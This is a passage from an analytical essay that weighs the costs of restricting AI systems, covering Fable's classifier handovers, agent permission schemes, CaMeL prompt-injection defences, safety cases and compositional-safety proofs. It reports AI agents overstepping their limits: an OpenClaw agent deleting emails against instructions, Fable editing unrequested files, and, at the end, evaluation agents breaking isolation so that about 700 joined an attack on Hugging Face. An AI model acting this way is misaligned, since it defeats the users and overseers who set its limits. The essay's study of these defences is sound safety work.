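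Fable 5.1 was still ahead of the other models in Anthropic's comparison, including Opus 5 at 52.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 37.3%. It also led Opus 5 by 77.9% to 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long tasks on an ordinary computer desktop, even though any task on which the safeguards intervened counted as zero. On questions about a large collection of US Treasury documents, Fable 5.1 with its safeguards scored 80.2%, against 79.0% for the previous model, Mythos 5, without them. These are different models, so that result doesn't measure how much the safeguards lower scores, but it suggests that the loss on office work is small enough for one generation of progress to offset.

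A long task is more likely than a short one to cross a system's boundary at least once. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on rebuilding whole programs from their documentation and a working copy, using both single agents and groups. The fallback model took over for fewer than 1% of turns, but this happened at least once in 72% of attempts. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of a handover, a job of 127 turns would have a 72% chance of at least one. A boundary that hardly affects short conversations can therefore interrupt most long projects. The interruption may not matter if the fallback completes the turn adequately, but a system that stopped instead of handing over would fail most attempts.

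The classifiers can also misclassify simple questions. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist describes asking Fable 5, the earlier version, "What is protein?" and getting an answer from the weaker model. Anthropic has since fixed this, and its biology safeguards now intervene 85% less often on harmless questions, according to company figures reported by paddo. The classifiers are still cautious because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin while it works to improve their accuracy.

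Users need to know when a handover has happened. Anthropic first planned to secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be developing advanced language models. Researchers objected so strongly that the company switched within days to an open handover to Opus 4.8. A customer who knows about the handover can rephrase the question or use another product. Hidden degradation gives the customer a poor answer that looks normal, as MYCIN would have given its users for cholera. Even open handovers can confuse people. When Fable 5 returned to the market in July, paddo recalls, many users thought Anthropic had made the model worse, until an outside tester found that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

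The choice of recipient also matters. In the invented example, the people who received the difficult messages were nearly as accurate on them as the system was on the easy ones. Fable's difficult requests go to a weaker model, and Anthropic found that this made the whole system slightly less well behaved than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the weaker model answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. The classifier correctly sent risky requests away, but the combined system failed because the model receiving them was less able to judge them.

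### Do models know their own limits?

Fable's classifiers detect dangerous subjects, but they don't estimate whether the model is likely to answer correctly, which the handover calculation requires. General models also have limits of this kind, and these can be sharp. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks, Anthropic found that a given model's success rate was either at least 80% or at most 20% on about two-thirds of the tasks. Fable 5.1's average of 52.6% therefore combines many tasks it usually solves with others it usually fails.

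This would make handovers very effective if the model or some other component could tell the two groups apart beforehand. But a better model isn't always better at declining to answer when it should. In a test of factual questions answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

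More effort doesn't reliably keep a model within the limits of its task either. On the programming benchmark FrontierCode, an answer fails if it changes files outside the request, even when the changes are useful. Fable 5.1 scored best at medium effort. With more effort, it solved more of the problems but also made more unrequested changes, such as editing a nearby help page. Telling it to be brief reduced these changes. That is encouraging for developers who want agents to stay within a narrow role, but they can't assume that a more capable model will stay within it unprompted.

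A general system can be far from dependable on broad tasks, as legal work shows. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on 1,235 assignments of the kind a law firm's partner might give a junior colleague, each typically with 56 requirements. The model met 90.8% of the requirements on average, but it met all of them in only 19.1% of the assignments, so a partner would have to check nearly all of its work. If narrow systems fail on unusual cases, their failures should be weighed against those of a general system, which also makes mistakes and may be no better at spotting them.

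### Specialised models and missing knowledge

Developers can make a model itself narrow, instead of giving a general model a narrow role. The two approaches increasingly overlap. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5, with only high-level human guidance, trained a scientific model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* despite being 100 times smaller. Anthropic had not yet published the details, and a company has reason to choose its best example. If the result holds up, it supports both sides of Carlsmith's comparison, because the small specialist was better and cheaper to run than a larger one, but it took a general system to make it.

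General models also gain a lot from narrow tools. Fable 5.1 answered 42.6% of questions about specialised charts correctly when it could only look at them, and 86.2% when it could also crop the images and analyse them with ordinary software. The software can't interpret a chart by itself. The best results for such work come from a general model that uses narrow tools, so a developer doesn't have to choose between a general system and a specialised one.

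Another way to make a model narrower is to remove dangerous knowledge. Hyland and colleagues argue that it can be difficult to limit harmful abilities in one large model without damaging its general abilities. That seems to depend on what the developer removes. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, working with the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, filtered material on dangerous biology out of the text they used to train language models. They found no noticeable loss on unrelated tests. The models could still use the missing facts when someone supplied them in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection in a system that can search for documents.

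Facts about particular pathogens are relatively easy to separate from other knowledge, but Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that planning and persuasion are not, because useful work depends on the same skills as misuse. Removing knowledge also affects every user of the model. Anthropic can give a vetted biologist looser safeguards on the same model, but a developer that has filtered the training data would need to train or adapt another model for her. However, the filtered model has no classifier that could wrongly flag a question about protein as a threat, so it avoids the kind of accidental performance loss that Fable showed on Terminal-Bench.

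### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis test these ideas outside software. Waymo runs them inside defined areas of certain cities, and it maps the streets and tests its cars in each area before opening it. Engineers call the places and conditions in which an automated car may drive its operational design domain. By the spring of 2025, Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week, so a narrow operating area had not stopped it from building a substantial business.

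Part of the advantage of restricting self-driving cars to a set area is that the boundary is easy to recognise. A car can check a map to see whether a destination lies outside the area, but a system limited to refunds has no equally simple way to check whether a customer's message is outside its scope. The restriction also keeps the cars in conditions that resemble their tests. Carlsmith notes that, in general, it is easier to ensure an AI behaves safely in circumstances close to those in which people have already verified its behaviour. He adds that the match is never complete because the world changes.

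In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could handle a dark signal by stopping and taking turns with other traffic, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm this. The cars had recognised an unusual situation, as a good narrow system should. However, so many asked at once that the staff couldn't keep up. Some cars stood still in the road, and Waymo suspended the service. The calculation for the kitchenware company assumes that unfamiliar messages arrive steadily. If a faulty batch of saucepans produced a month's worth in one afternoon, customers would have to wait or the system would have to answer without help.

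Tesla chose a more general approach. Owners could use its driving software on most roads, but a driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over. When Tesla opened its own taxi service in Austin in June 2025, it also kept the cars within part of the city and put an employee in each one. The software could drive in many places with supervision, but it couldn't yet support a taxi service in all those places without it.

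The safety figures for the two approaches are hard to compare. Waymo's researchers have reported fewer injuries per mile for cars with nobody at the wheel than for human drivers on comparable roads. In supervised driving, a person sometimes prevents a crash, so those figures don't show how the software would have done alone. The comparison with human drivers matters most to a city deciding whether to allow the cars, but it is the wrong one for choosing between a narrow and a general system.

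Waymo has expanded one area at a time, much as Drexler's collection grows by adding services. Each new area requires mapping, testing and local staff. A rival whose cars could safely drive anywhere without supervision would avoid much of that expense. This would particularly help it in small towns, which may never have enough passengers to cover those costs.

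## What do limits on an AI's actions cost?

Waymo limits where its cars may drive, but inside those areas a car steers and brakes without asking anyone. A developer can also limit what a system may do at each step, whatever the task. Some forms of limit reduce a system's capability much more than others.

### Advice, permissions and approval

An advisory or read-only system, the kind of tool Gwern argued against, leaves every action to a person. In the supplier example, it would compare the three bids, point out the clash over March and draft the order. The purchasing manager would then place the order and pay the deposit herself. If that takes her 15 minutes and her time costs €36 an hour, each purchase costs €9 more.

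Fixed permissions let a component act alone within set bounds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which developers can set them: which tools are visible to a component, whether the current step needs a tool, details such as the recipient and amount, how much information comes back, and how much authority the component can pass on. Besides having limits on payees and amounts, the payment component might be shown only the payment tool and receive a confirmation without the account balance. Software can make these checks almost instantly, so the main drawback is that they block some legitimate work. For example, the deposit has to wait if the best supplier isn't on the approved list.

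Under human approval, the system can propose any action, but a person must accept it before the system carries it out. If a purchase takes 20 actions, including opening documents and sending emails, and the manager spends 30 seconds approving each, she spends ten minutes, which is the €6 per purchase assumed earlier. If she approves only the order and the payment, she spends one minute, which costs €0.60. An agent working overnight would also have to stop at its first request for approval and wait until morning.

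### An economy restricted to tools

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND, estimates what it would cost to keep AI in an assisting role throughout an economy. It compares two scenarios for 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI helps people but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI can do any job a person can, including research, and firms can add agents by buying more computing hardware.

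In Tool World, output is

*Y* = *K*ᵅ(*AL*)¹⁻ᵅ,

where *K* is physical capital, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of human workers, and α is 0.35. In Agent World it is

*Y* = *K*ᵅ(*A*(*L* + *ωN*))¹⁻ᵅ,

where *N* is the number of AI agents and each does the work of *ω* people, with *ω* between 1 and 10. Tool World's workforce grows only with the population, at 0.5% to 0.7% a year, while *N* can grow much faster. Research, which raises *A*, works similarly. Tools make each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, but an agent is a researcher in its own right and equals between 1 and 20 people.

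Across 1,000 simulations with different assumptions, growth averaged 5.8% a year in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World, barely above the 1.8% in an economy without AI. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's, but a few simulations with explosive growth account for much of that average. At the median growth rates of 4.6% and 2.0%, the ratio after 20 years would be (1.046 / 1.02)²⁰, or about 1.65. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of simulations. The gap depended most on how much computing it takes to run one agent, which Sytsma varied a thousandfold because nobody knows the true figure.

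The model's assumptions favour Agent World over Tool World. Tools raise output only by helping researchers, so software that lets an accountant finish in half the time adds nothing directly to output. Agents can replace workers perfectly in Agent World, but Sytsma notes that studies of present AI suggest it complements human labour instead, which would make Agent World grow more slowly.

The model also assumes that agents are safe and do what people want. It leaves out unemployment, political opposition, income distribution and competition between countries, and has no explicit limit on energy. Sytsma therefore presents the results as an upper bound on the economic benefits of agents. He calculates that the safety and other benefits of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP to justify giving up Agent World's extra output until 2045. He considers this threshold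 fairly modest, given how bad an AI catastrophe could be.

Neither world contains a restricted system like the one in question, whose components can act alone but only within limits. Sytsma found that growth improved only slightly when agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, but enormously when they made up more than 90%. That counts against using few agents, but it doesn't show what happens when a country uses many agents and limits what each may do. To learn that, we have to look at experiments on the agents themselves.

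### Planning before reading

Most of these experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks involving email, banking, workplace chat and travel. Its designers built it to test defences against prompt injection, but researchers also run the tasks without any attack to measure how much useful work a defence prevents.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is one of the strictest defences. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model reads emails, web pages and other outside material but has no tools. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and can check every action against security rules.

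In the supplier example, the planner would write a program without seeing any bids. The program would read the bids, rank them by price, order from the cheapest supplier and pay the deposit. A hidden instruction in a bid can't add a payment, because the program is already written. For the same reason, no step can be added when a bid contains something harmless that the planner didn't expect. If one bid is in dollars and the program has no step for converting currencies, the ranking may be wrong.

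Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under CaMeL and 84% without it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's, but later tests found much larger losses. In *AgentSys* (2026), the small model GPT-4o-mini completed 63.5% of tasks without a defence and 30.0% under CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that 29 of 97 tasks were completed under CaMeL and 59 under the paper's own design, which lets the agent choose each step after seeing the result of the last. Both papers promote rival designs, so their researchers may have put less effort into making CaMeL work well.

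That concern applies less to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which extends CaMeL and was co-written by one of its original designers. The researchers tested five models on 112 tasks in which an orchestrator and four specialised agents answer questions about industrial equipment. Putting each agent under CaMeL lowered success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Because one agent could still pass hostile text to another as an instruction, the researchers added a rule that agents must send outside data separately from instructions. This lowered success by a further 3.2 points on average, but by only 0.85 for the two strongest models.

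Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. In some cases, an agent couldn't find readings for the requested period and returned readings from a nearby period, and the orchestrator's program continued with the wrong data. Similarly, a contract component could return last year's contract, and the rest of the purchase would go ahead using it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested a much milder restriction, dividing AgentDojo's tools among two to four agents under an orchestrator, without CaMeL. Average success was 71.7%, compared with 71.0% for a single agent with all the tools. The weakest model gained 5.2 points, while GPT-5.5 lost 2.1 and Fable 5 lost 4.1, but all these changes were within the margin of error. This is encouraging for the purchasing system, which similarly separates the ordering tool from the payment tool.

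Planning ahead is harder for an agent that uses a computer through its screen, because it normally has to look at the screen to know where to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many situations, such as a cookie pop-up. The planner's programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo. On tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without restrictions, the restricted version succeeded 28.4% of the time on the first attempt. It completed 56.9% at least once in five attempts, but the extra attempts help a user only if something can identify the successful one.

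Foerster and colleagues also report that the restriction improved a small model's results by up to 19%. The 19% figure compares three restricted attempts with the unrestricted score, and the restricted system had a separate planner. On the first attempt, the restricted system completed 51 of the 339 tasks that software could score, while the unrestricted model completed 60. The restricted system used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unrestricted one. A similar design that called the planner at every step had comparable success but used 29.6 times as many tokens.

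### Filtering tools and checking actions

Other designs let the agent change its plan but restrict the tools it can use. One is a tool filter, in which a model reads the task and selects the tools the agent will need. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), an agent completed 69.7% of 76 tasks with a tool filter and 67.1% without a defence. In *NOMOS* (2026), a tool filter reduced success from 79.2% to 58.3% because the filter removed tools that the tasks required.

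*NOMOS* instead proposes turning a written policy into automatic checks on each action. With these checks, the agent completed 70.8% of tasks, a loss of 8.3 points. The test consisted of three attempts at each of 16 tasks, so the loss amounts to four attempts and could easily be due to chance. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a similar loss of 8.6 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under a design that limits the authority agents can pass to one another.

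| Restriction | Reported in | Change in success on ordinary tasks, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, GPT-4o-mini | *AgentSys* | −33.6 |
| CaMeL, average of five models | Peters-Gill and colleagues | −21.6 |
| CaMeL, two strongest models | Peters-Gill and colleagues | −13.4 |
| Tool filter | *NOMOS* | −20.8 |
| Tool filter | *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls* | +2.6 |
| Limits on delegation | *Bounded Agents* | −8.6 |
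| Policy checks on each action | *NOMOS* | −8.3 |
| Tools divided among agents | Peters-Gill and colleagues | +0.7 |

The models and tasks differ, so the table doesn't rank the restrictions precisely. The two results for tool filters show that a filter barely reduces performance if it selects the right tools, but makes the task impossible if it leaves out a necessary one.

Choosing the right permissions for each task is difficult. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) used 600 written requests from an imaginary company with six departments and 15 possible permissions. Giving each agent only its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the access it would have had with all 15, counting dangerous permissions more heavily. Adding a small model that predicted the permissions for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%. But in a test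 on 100 requests, the model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of cases.

Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld a necessary permission in 11% of cases, but it granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of cases while remaining precise in what it granted, and neither model met that standard at any setting.

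No agent carried out these requests, so 21% is not a failure rate. A person could grant the missing permission. If 21 of the kitchenware company's 100 purchases each needed one minute of the manager's time, the total cost would be €12.60. That is a small amount if she is available, but automatic refusals with nobody to appeal to could stop all 21 purchases.

Agents also use more access than they need. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an earlier test offered 11 agents a choice of tools in 544 scenarios. Six of them chose a tool with unnecessary privileges more than 30% of the time, although a more limited one would have been enough. A company that sets permissions based on what an unrestricted agent uses would therefore grant too many.

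### How people respond to approval requests

Human approval would prevent many tasks from being wrongly blocked, if people read the requests. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Users may be approving without thinking, or most of the requests may be harmless.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them harmful, and the user refuses 70. If she reads carefully, she could stop all five, but if she refuses at random, she will stop only 0.35 of them on average. The approval rate is 93% in both cases, so it doesn't measure how much protection she provides. A better test would be to insert some harmful requests and count how many she refuses.

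The figure does suggest that most interruptions change nothing. If the manager reviews 20 requests per purchase and approves 93% of them, she rejects only one or two. If the system asked her only about orders and payments, she would have more time for the requests that matter, but she would no longer catch an email that revealed one bidder's price to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should measure the burden on users and the number of wrongly refused actions as well as the attacks prevented.

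### OpenClaw and the demand for access

The popularity of the AI agent OpenClaw in early 2026 showed that many people would accept considerable risk to avoid such limits. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the agent as free, open-source software. Users run it on their own computers, send it instructions through messaging apps, and can let it read their email, change files and run commands. Within weeks of its sudden rise in January, more than 100,000 people had starred it on the software-sharing site GitHub.

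Security researchers soon found hundreds of malicious add-ons in its public library. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, wrote in February that her agent had started deleting her emails even though she had told it to ask before acting. She thought it had lost the instruction when it compacted its context. A permission enforced by software outside the model would not have disappeared this way.

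Some technology companies barred employees from using OpenClaw on work computers, and in March Chinese authorities restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. The episode supports the premise that some users want unrestricted agents, but not that all do. Starring a project on GitHub is free, so a star doesn't show that a person uses the software, let alone would pay for it. The organisations that refused OpenClaw often had more to lose. A developer selling to them might gain customers by offering narrower permissions.

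### Paying for safety only where the risk is greatest

Ozzie Gooen argues in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* that developers could reserve expensive safeguards for the small share of AI actions that could cause a catastrophe. Such a safeguard might be a more thoroughly vetted model, or extra computation to check an action before it happens. Companies already do something similar when they give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and make everyone else send a request.

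If 0.1% of actions cost 100 times as much as usual and the rest cost the same as before, the total is

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099

times the original cost. Gooen rounds the increase of 9.9% to 10%. The calculation assumes that something can sort the actions perfectly. Suppose it finds every risky action but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The total is then

0.001 × 100 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 100 + 0.999 × 0.99 × 1 ≈ 2.09,

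so the cost roughly doubles. Only about one in 11 flagged actions is actually risky. To keep the increase below 20%, the sorter could flag no more than about 0.1% of harmless actions by mistake.

The calculation also assumes that all actions initially cost the same. One of Gooen's examples of critical work, moving a large company's database, could take far more computing than a typical action. The increase in total cost depends on the riskiest actions' share of the initial cost, so if the riskiest 0.1% of actions used 2% of the computing, making them 100 times as expensive would nearly triple the total.

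Gooen suggests that developers can find the critical actions by learning which tasks are most dangerous, or by arranging the work so that the danger lies in a small part of it. The purchasing system does the second by giving only one component access to the money. If payment is one of 20 actions that cost the same, a safeguard that made it cost 100 times as much would make the whole purchase almost six times as expensive, so the safeguard has to cost far less than that. One that tripled the cost of payment would add 10% to the total, and checking the payee against an approved list would add almost nothing.

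The competitive case against restriction is weaker when limits burden only some of a system's actions, because that case usually assumes they burden everything the system does. A developer could nearly match its rivals' price and speed on ordinary work and be slow only where customers may want caution anyway. Rules could also reserve certain decisions for vetted agents, as Gooen suggests, so that the burden fell on every developer.

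Gooen concedes that the plan would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks, though he doesn't expect this. Suppose the safeguards cover the riskiest 0.1% of actions and prevent 90% of the harm from them. If those actions account for 95% of all expected harm, the safeguards prevent 85.5% of it, but if they account for only 20%, the safeguards prevent 18%. The safeguards are equally burdensome in both cases.

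How widely the risk is spread across actions may depend on how the harm happens. Stealing the company's money requires a payment, so checking payments is a good defence. But suppose the bid component slightly favours one supplier, and the company overpays by €20 on each of 10,000 purchases. It loses €200,000 though no single action looks dangerous, so even a thorough check of each payment finds nothing wrong.

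## Is a divided system easier to audit?

If the bid component favours one supplier, an auditor will notice only by comparing many purchases. This is fairly easy in the divided system because the bid component received only the bids and the specification. The auditor can take 1,000 old sets of bids, swap the suppliers' names and run the component again. If the rankings change with the names, she has found the bias. She could try the same test on a unified agent, but its choice might also have depended on emails, old contracts and its memory of earlier purchases, and she would have to reproduce all of these for each run.

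### Records at the boundaries

Suppose the auditor wants to know why the company paid a deposit to supplier C. The payment component received an order number, a name and an amount. The ordering component received an instruction from the orchestrator, which had a ranked table and a list of contract dates. At each boundary, she can compare what a component received with what it returned. If the table ranked supplier B first and the instruction named C without giving a reason, she would examine the orchestrator. A unified agent also leaves a log of the documents it opened and the payments it made, but it chooses the supplier inside the model, and the log includes only the reasoning the agent wrote down.

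Messages between components are also useful evidence because other components act on them. A unified agent might write out a plan when asked and then do something else. In a divided system, the payment component gets the amount only from the message it receives, so the message has to contain the amount that the company actually pays. The messages are therefore good evidence of the instructions that components receive. They are weaker evidence of the reasons for those instructions, since the orchestrator can write "C is cheapest overall" when it isn't.

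An auditor might also have more to read in a divided system. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, groups with an orchestrator took nearly four times as many turns as single agents.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Researchers have tested how well automated methods can trace a group's failure to its cause. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the usual test. People mark the earliest step in a transcript whose error made the task fail, and the method has to find that step. Step accuracy is the share of cases in which it picks the right step. Agent accuracy is the share in which it picks a step by the right agent, even if that agent made the mistake at a different step.

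Early attempts to trace failures in multi-agent systems had poor results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who collected failure logs from 127 such systems. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than chance. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes a later method that first identifies which steps depended on which others. It identified the responsible agent about 77% of the time, and the decisive step in 29% of the hand-crafted cases in its benchmark and 52% of the automatically generated ones.

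Some of the difficulty comes from the tests. According to *DoVer* (2025), numbering the steps in the log and reminding the model of the annotators' guidance raised GPT-4o's step accuracy from 6% to 24%. The annotators' labels are also uncertain, so a method can lose marks for a defensible answer. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports a looser score, which accepts an answer within a fixed number of steps of the right one. That precision may be enough for an auditor, who can read the surrounding steps.

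But a complete log may not settle what caused a failure. In one example from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, the user wanted something within a five-minute walk, and the log first showed at step 19 that this condition had not been met. The orchestrator had left the condition out at step 14, and the agent that carried out the instruction had neglected it at step 16, so either could be to blame. The purchasing system could fail in the same way if the orchestrator did not pass on the March deadline and the ordering component did not check whether there was one.

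None of these tests includes a unified agent for comparison, so they can't establish that division makes failures easier to trace. They do suggest that defined roles help an auditor find the component to examine more often than they help her find the decision that caused the failure. That is useful to a company that only wants to retest or replace a faulty component, but it doesn't help an auditor much if she needs to know whether the component made an honest mistake.

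### What a claim of limited capability requires

An auditor also wants to know what a system could have done, and dividing the system helps more with this question. Engineers in dangerous industries address such questions in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and AI developers have recently begun to adopt them.

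*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts the claims made in safety cases. Some claims rest on what a system cannot do. The limit may be a control outside the model, such as blocked access to a database or a short list of permitted tools. It may also be intrinsic, meaning that it depends on the model's own knowledge or trained behaviour, such as refusing certain requests. A refusal by a separate filter counts as a control.

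Lee and colleagues require an auditor to inspect the mechanism behind such a claim or try to defeat it. In the purchasing system, this might work as follows.

| Limit | Claim | What the auditor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Access (control) | The bid component can't open the payroll files | Read its account's permissions, then try to open the files through it |
| Tools (control) | The payment component can use only the payment tool | Check which calls the software accepts, then attempt others |
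| Goals (intrinsic) | The orchestrator never starts a purchase unasked | Run it in many situations that might tempt it to |

The auditor can use the first two claims to deduce what a component can't do. For example, a component with no route to the bank can't make a payment, however clever or badly behaved its model is. This holds only while those claims stay true, so she also needs evidence that nobody will change the permissions later. Her evidence for the claim about goals is only a sample of behaviour. If the orchestrator passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, she can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 similar situations. That would still allow up to 1,000 failures in a million purchases, and real situations may not resemble the tests.

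Dividing the work lets a developer replace some intrinsic claims with controls. If one agent reads the bids and can also pay, the auditor has to trust it not to obey a hostile instruction in a bid. With a separate bid component, the developer only has to show that the component can't pay. A control is also more likely to survive an update. Lee and colleagues point out that many companies build on models that other firms can change without notice. After such a change, the auditor would have to repeat her 3,000 tests, but the bid component would still have no access to the bank.

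Few published safety cases meet these standards. Lee and colleagues found that many didn't specify how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was, and that no more than 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after release. They add that the records in an audit trail must be authentic and traceable to a particular version of the system.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also argues that testing a finished system isn't enough. It compares AI with aerospace, where engineers consider a system safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, not just because it passed its tests. The paper objects to separate safety cases for separate stages of development, such as initial training, because the stages affect one another. A similar concern applies to separate cases for separate components, though traditional safety cases allow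 for it by analysing both the components and the whole system.

A safety case should state, for each claim, the facts that would defeat it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked case of this kind for a coding agent. Its conclusion is only that, once the controls and evidence are in place, someone could make the case that the agent is safe to deploy. For the payment component, the claim might be that it can pay only approved suppliers. That claim loses most of its value if the ordering component can add names to the approved list. The auditor could test the payment component for a year without discovering this, because the weakness is in the ordering component.

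### Readable parts and an unreadable whole

Critics of Drexler's open agency argue more generally that a system made of parts can behave in ways that none of its parts does, as when a company of decent people does something that none of them would have chosen. An auditor who understands every component must still work out how they interact. The critics add that a developer can also require a unified agent to write down its plans, and that a written plan might be deceptive in either design. They would want evidence of what was happening inside the model as it wrote the plan.

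Rules that are sensible individually can cause problems in combination. Suppose the finance department approves a supplier only after three successful orders, and the ordering component can order only from approved suppliers. Each rule is short and easy to understand, but together they prevent the company from ever using a new supplier. Anyone who reads both rules will see the problem, though a large system may have hundreds of rules in different places.

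The critics are right that readable parts don't guarantee a readable whole. This is less convincing as an argument for unified agents, because they have interactions too. A unified agent may combine a remark in an email with a clause in a contract inside the model, where an auditor can see even less of the interaction. The critics' point about plans is stronger, though a written plan can't give each step its own permissions.

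### Why safe components can be unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves mathematically that checking components one by one can't guarantee a safe system. The proof treats a system as a set of capabilities, such as searching a database or sending a message, and a set of rules by which some capabilities make others possible. A rule may require several capabilities, and it applies only when all of them are present.

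Take a component that can read payroll data and another that can send email outside the company. Call these capabilities *p* and *e*, and let *l* be the ability to leak salaries. There is one rule:

{*p*, *e*} → *l*.

The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything that can be reached from it by applying the rules as often as possible. Here

cl({*p*}) = {*p*}, cl({*e*}) = {*e*}, but cl({*p*, *e*}) = {*p*, *e*, *l*}.

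A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. If leaking salaries is forbidden, each component is safe alone, but the two are unsafe together. This example disproves the claim that safe components always make a safe system. It requires a rule with at least two prerequisites. If every rule had only one, the two components together could reach only what one or the other could already reach alone.

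Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of privileges for decades. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer unified agents, since an agent that can both read the payroll and send email has the closure {*p*, *e*, *l*} from the start. The danger of a divided system is that a company may test both components, find no problem and wrongly conclude that the salaries are secure.

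*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about what agents do, rather than what they can do. It describes pairs of agents that never call a dangerous program when they run alone, but do so on some inputs when they run together. For agents within fixed limits, an auditor could in principle check for such calls by running the system for long enough. But the number of steps this might take grows as *N*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of agents. If *N* is 1,000, that is a million steps for two agents and 10¹⁵ for five.

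### Which checks are practical

Spera's model is much easier to check because it leaves out the agents' behaviour. Computing a closure for a system with *n* capabilities and *m* rules, each with at most *k* prerequisites, takes a number of steps roughly proportional to *n* + *mk*. With 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules of up to four prerequisites, that is about 21,000 steps, which a computer can do almost instantly. When the company adds a tool or a rule, it can rerun the calculation before switching the change on.

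Preparing for every possible combination of components is harder. Spera proposes listing all the minimal unsafe sets, which are combinations of capabilities, such as {*p*, *e*}, that can reach something forbidden but become safe if any one capability is removed. With the full list, software can quickly check any new group of components by looking for one of these sets among their pooled capabilities. But the list can be very long. If a harmful action has 20 conditions, and either of two different capabilities can satisfy each one, those 40 capabilities contain 2²⁰ minimal unsafe sets, or more than a million. Spera also states that it is NP-hard to work out whether an attacker who can add several rules could make a safe system unsafe. No fast general method is known for NP-hard problems.

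The paper has mistakes that a company should know about before relying on it. By the paper's own definitions, checking whether a particular set of capabilities is minimally unsafe only requires computing the closure of the set, then removing each capability in turn and computing it again. That takes 11 quick calculations for a set of ten, but Spera wrongly classes the problem as coNP-complete, which would also make it hard. In the payroll example, the second capability brings a larger gain than the first because it also makes the leak possible, which contradicts the paper's theorem that extra capabilities bring diminishing gains. These errors don't affect the central proof, which is short enough for readers to verify.

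The calculation's usefulness depends on its assumptions. It needs a complete list of capabilities and rules, and will miss a leak by a route that nobody listed. It also assumes that the components pool everything they can do. If nothing the payroll component writes can ever reach the email component, the two can't leak salaries together. An auditor can represent this by adding a route for the data as a third prerequisite. If the company then closes that route, the leak disappears from the closure. The theorem is therefore a reason to control what passes between components, which a divided system allows. The model also treats capabilities as permanent, so it can't easily describe a payment component that loses its authority once the deposit has gone through.

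Rules with several prerequisites seem to be common in ordinary work. For example, booking a flight may require both a price and a visa check. Spera found such dependencies in 42.6% of 900 examples from two public benchmarks, though an automatic rule identified many of them and a planned replication on two more benchmarks is unfinished. Most of these dependencies are presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how often components combine to do damage.

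### When isolation fails

In July 2026, OpenAI evaluated its models' hacking skills using tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 eventually took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

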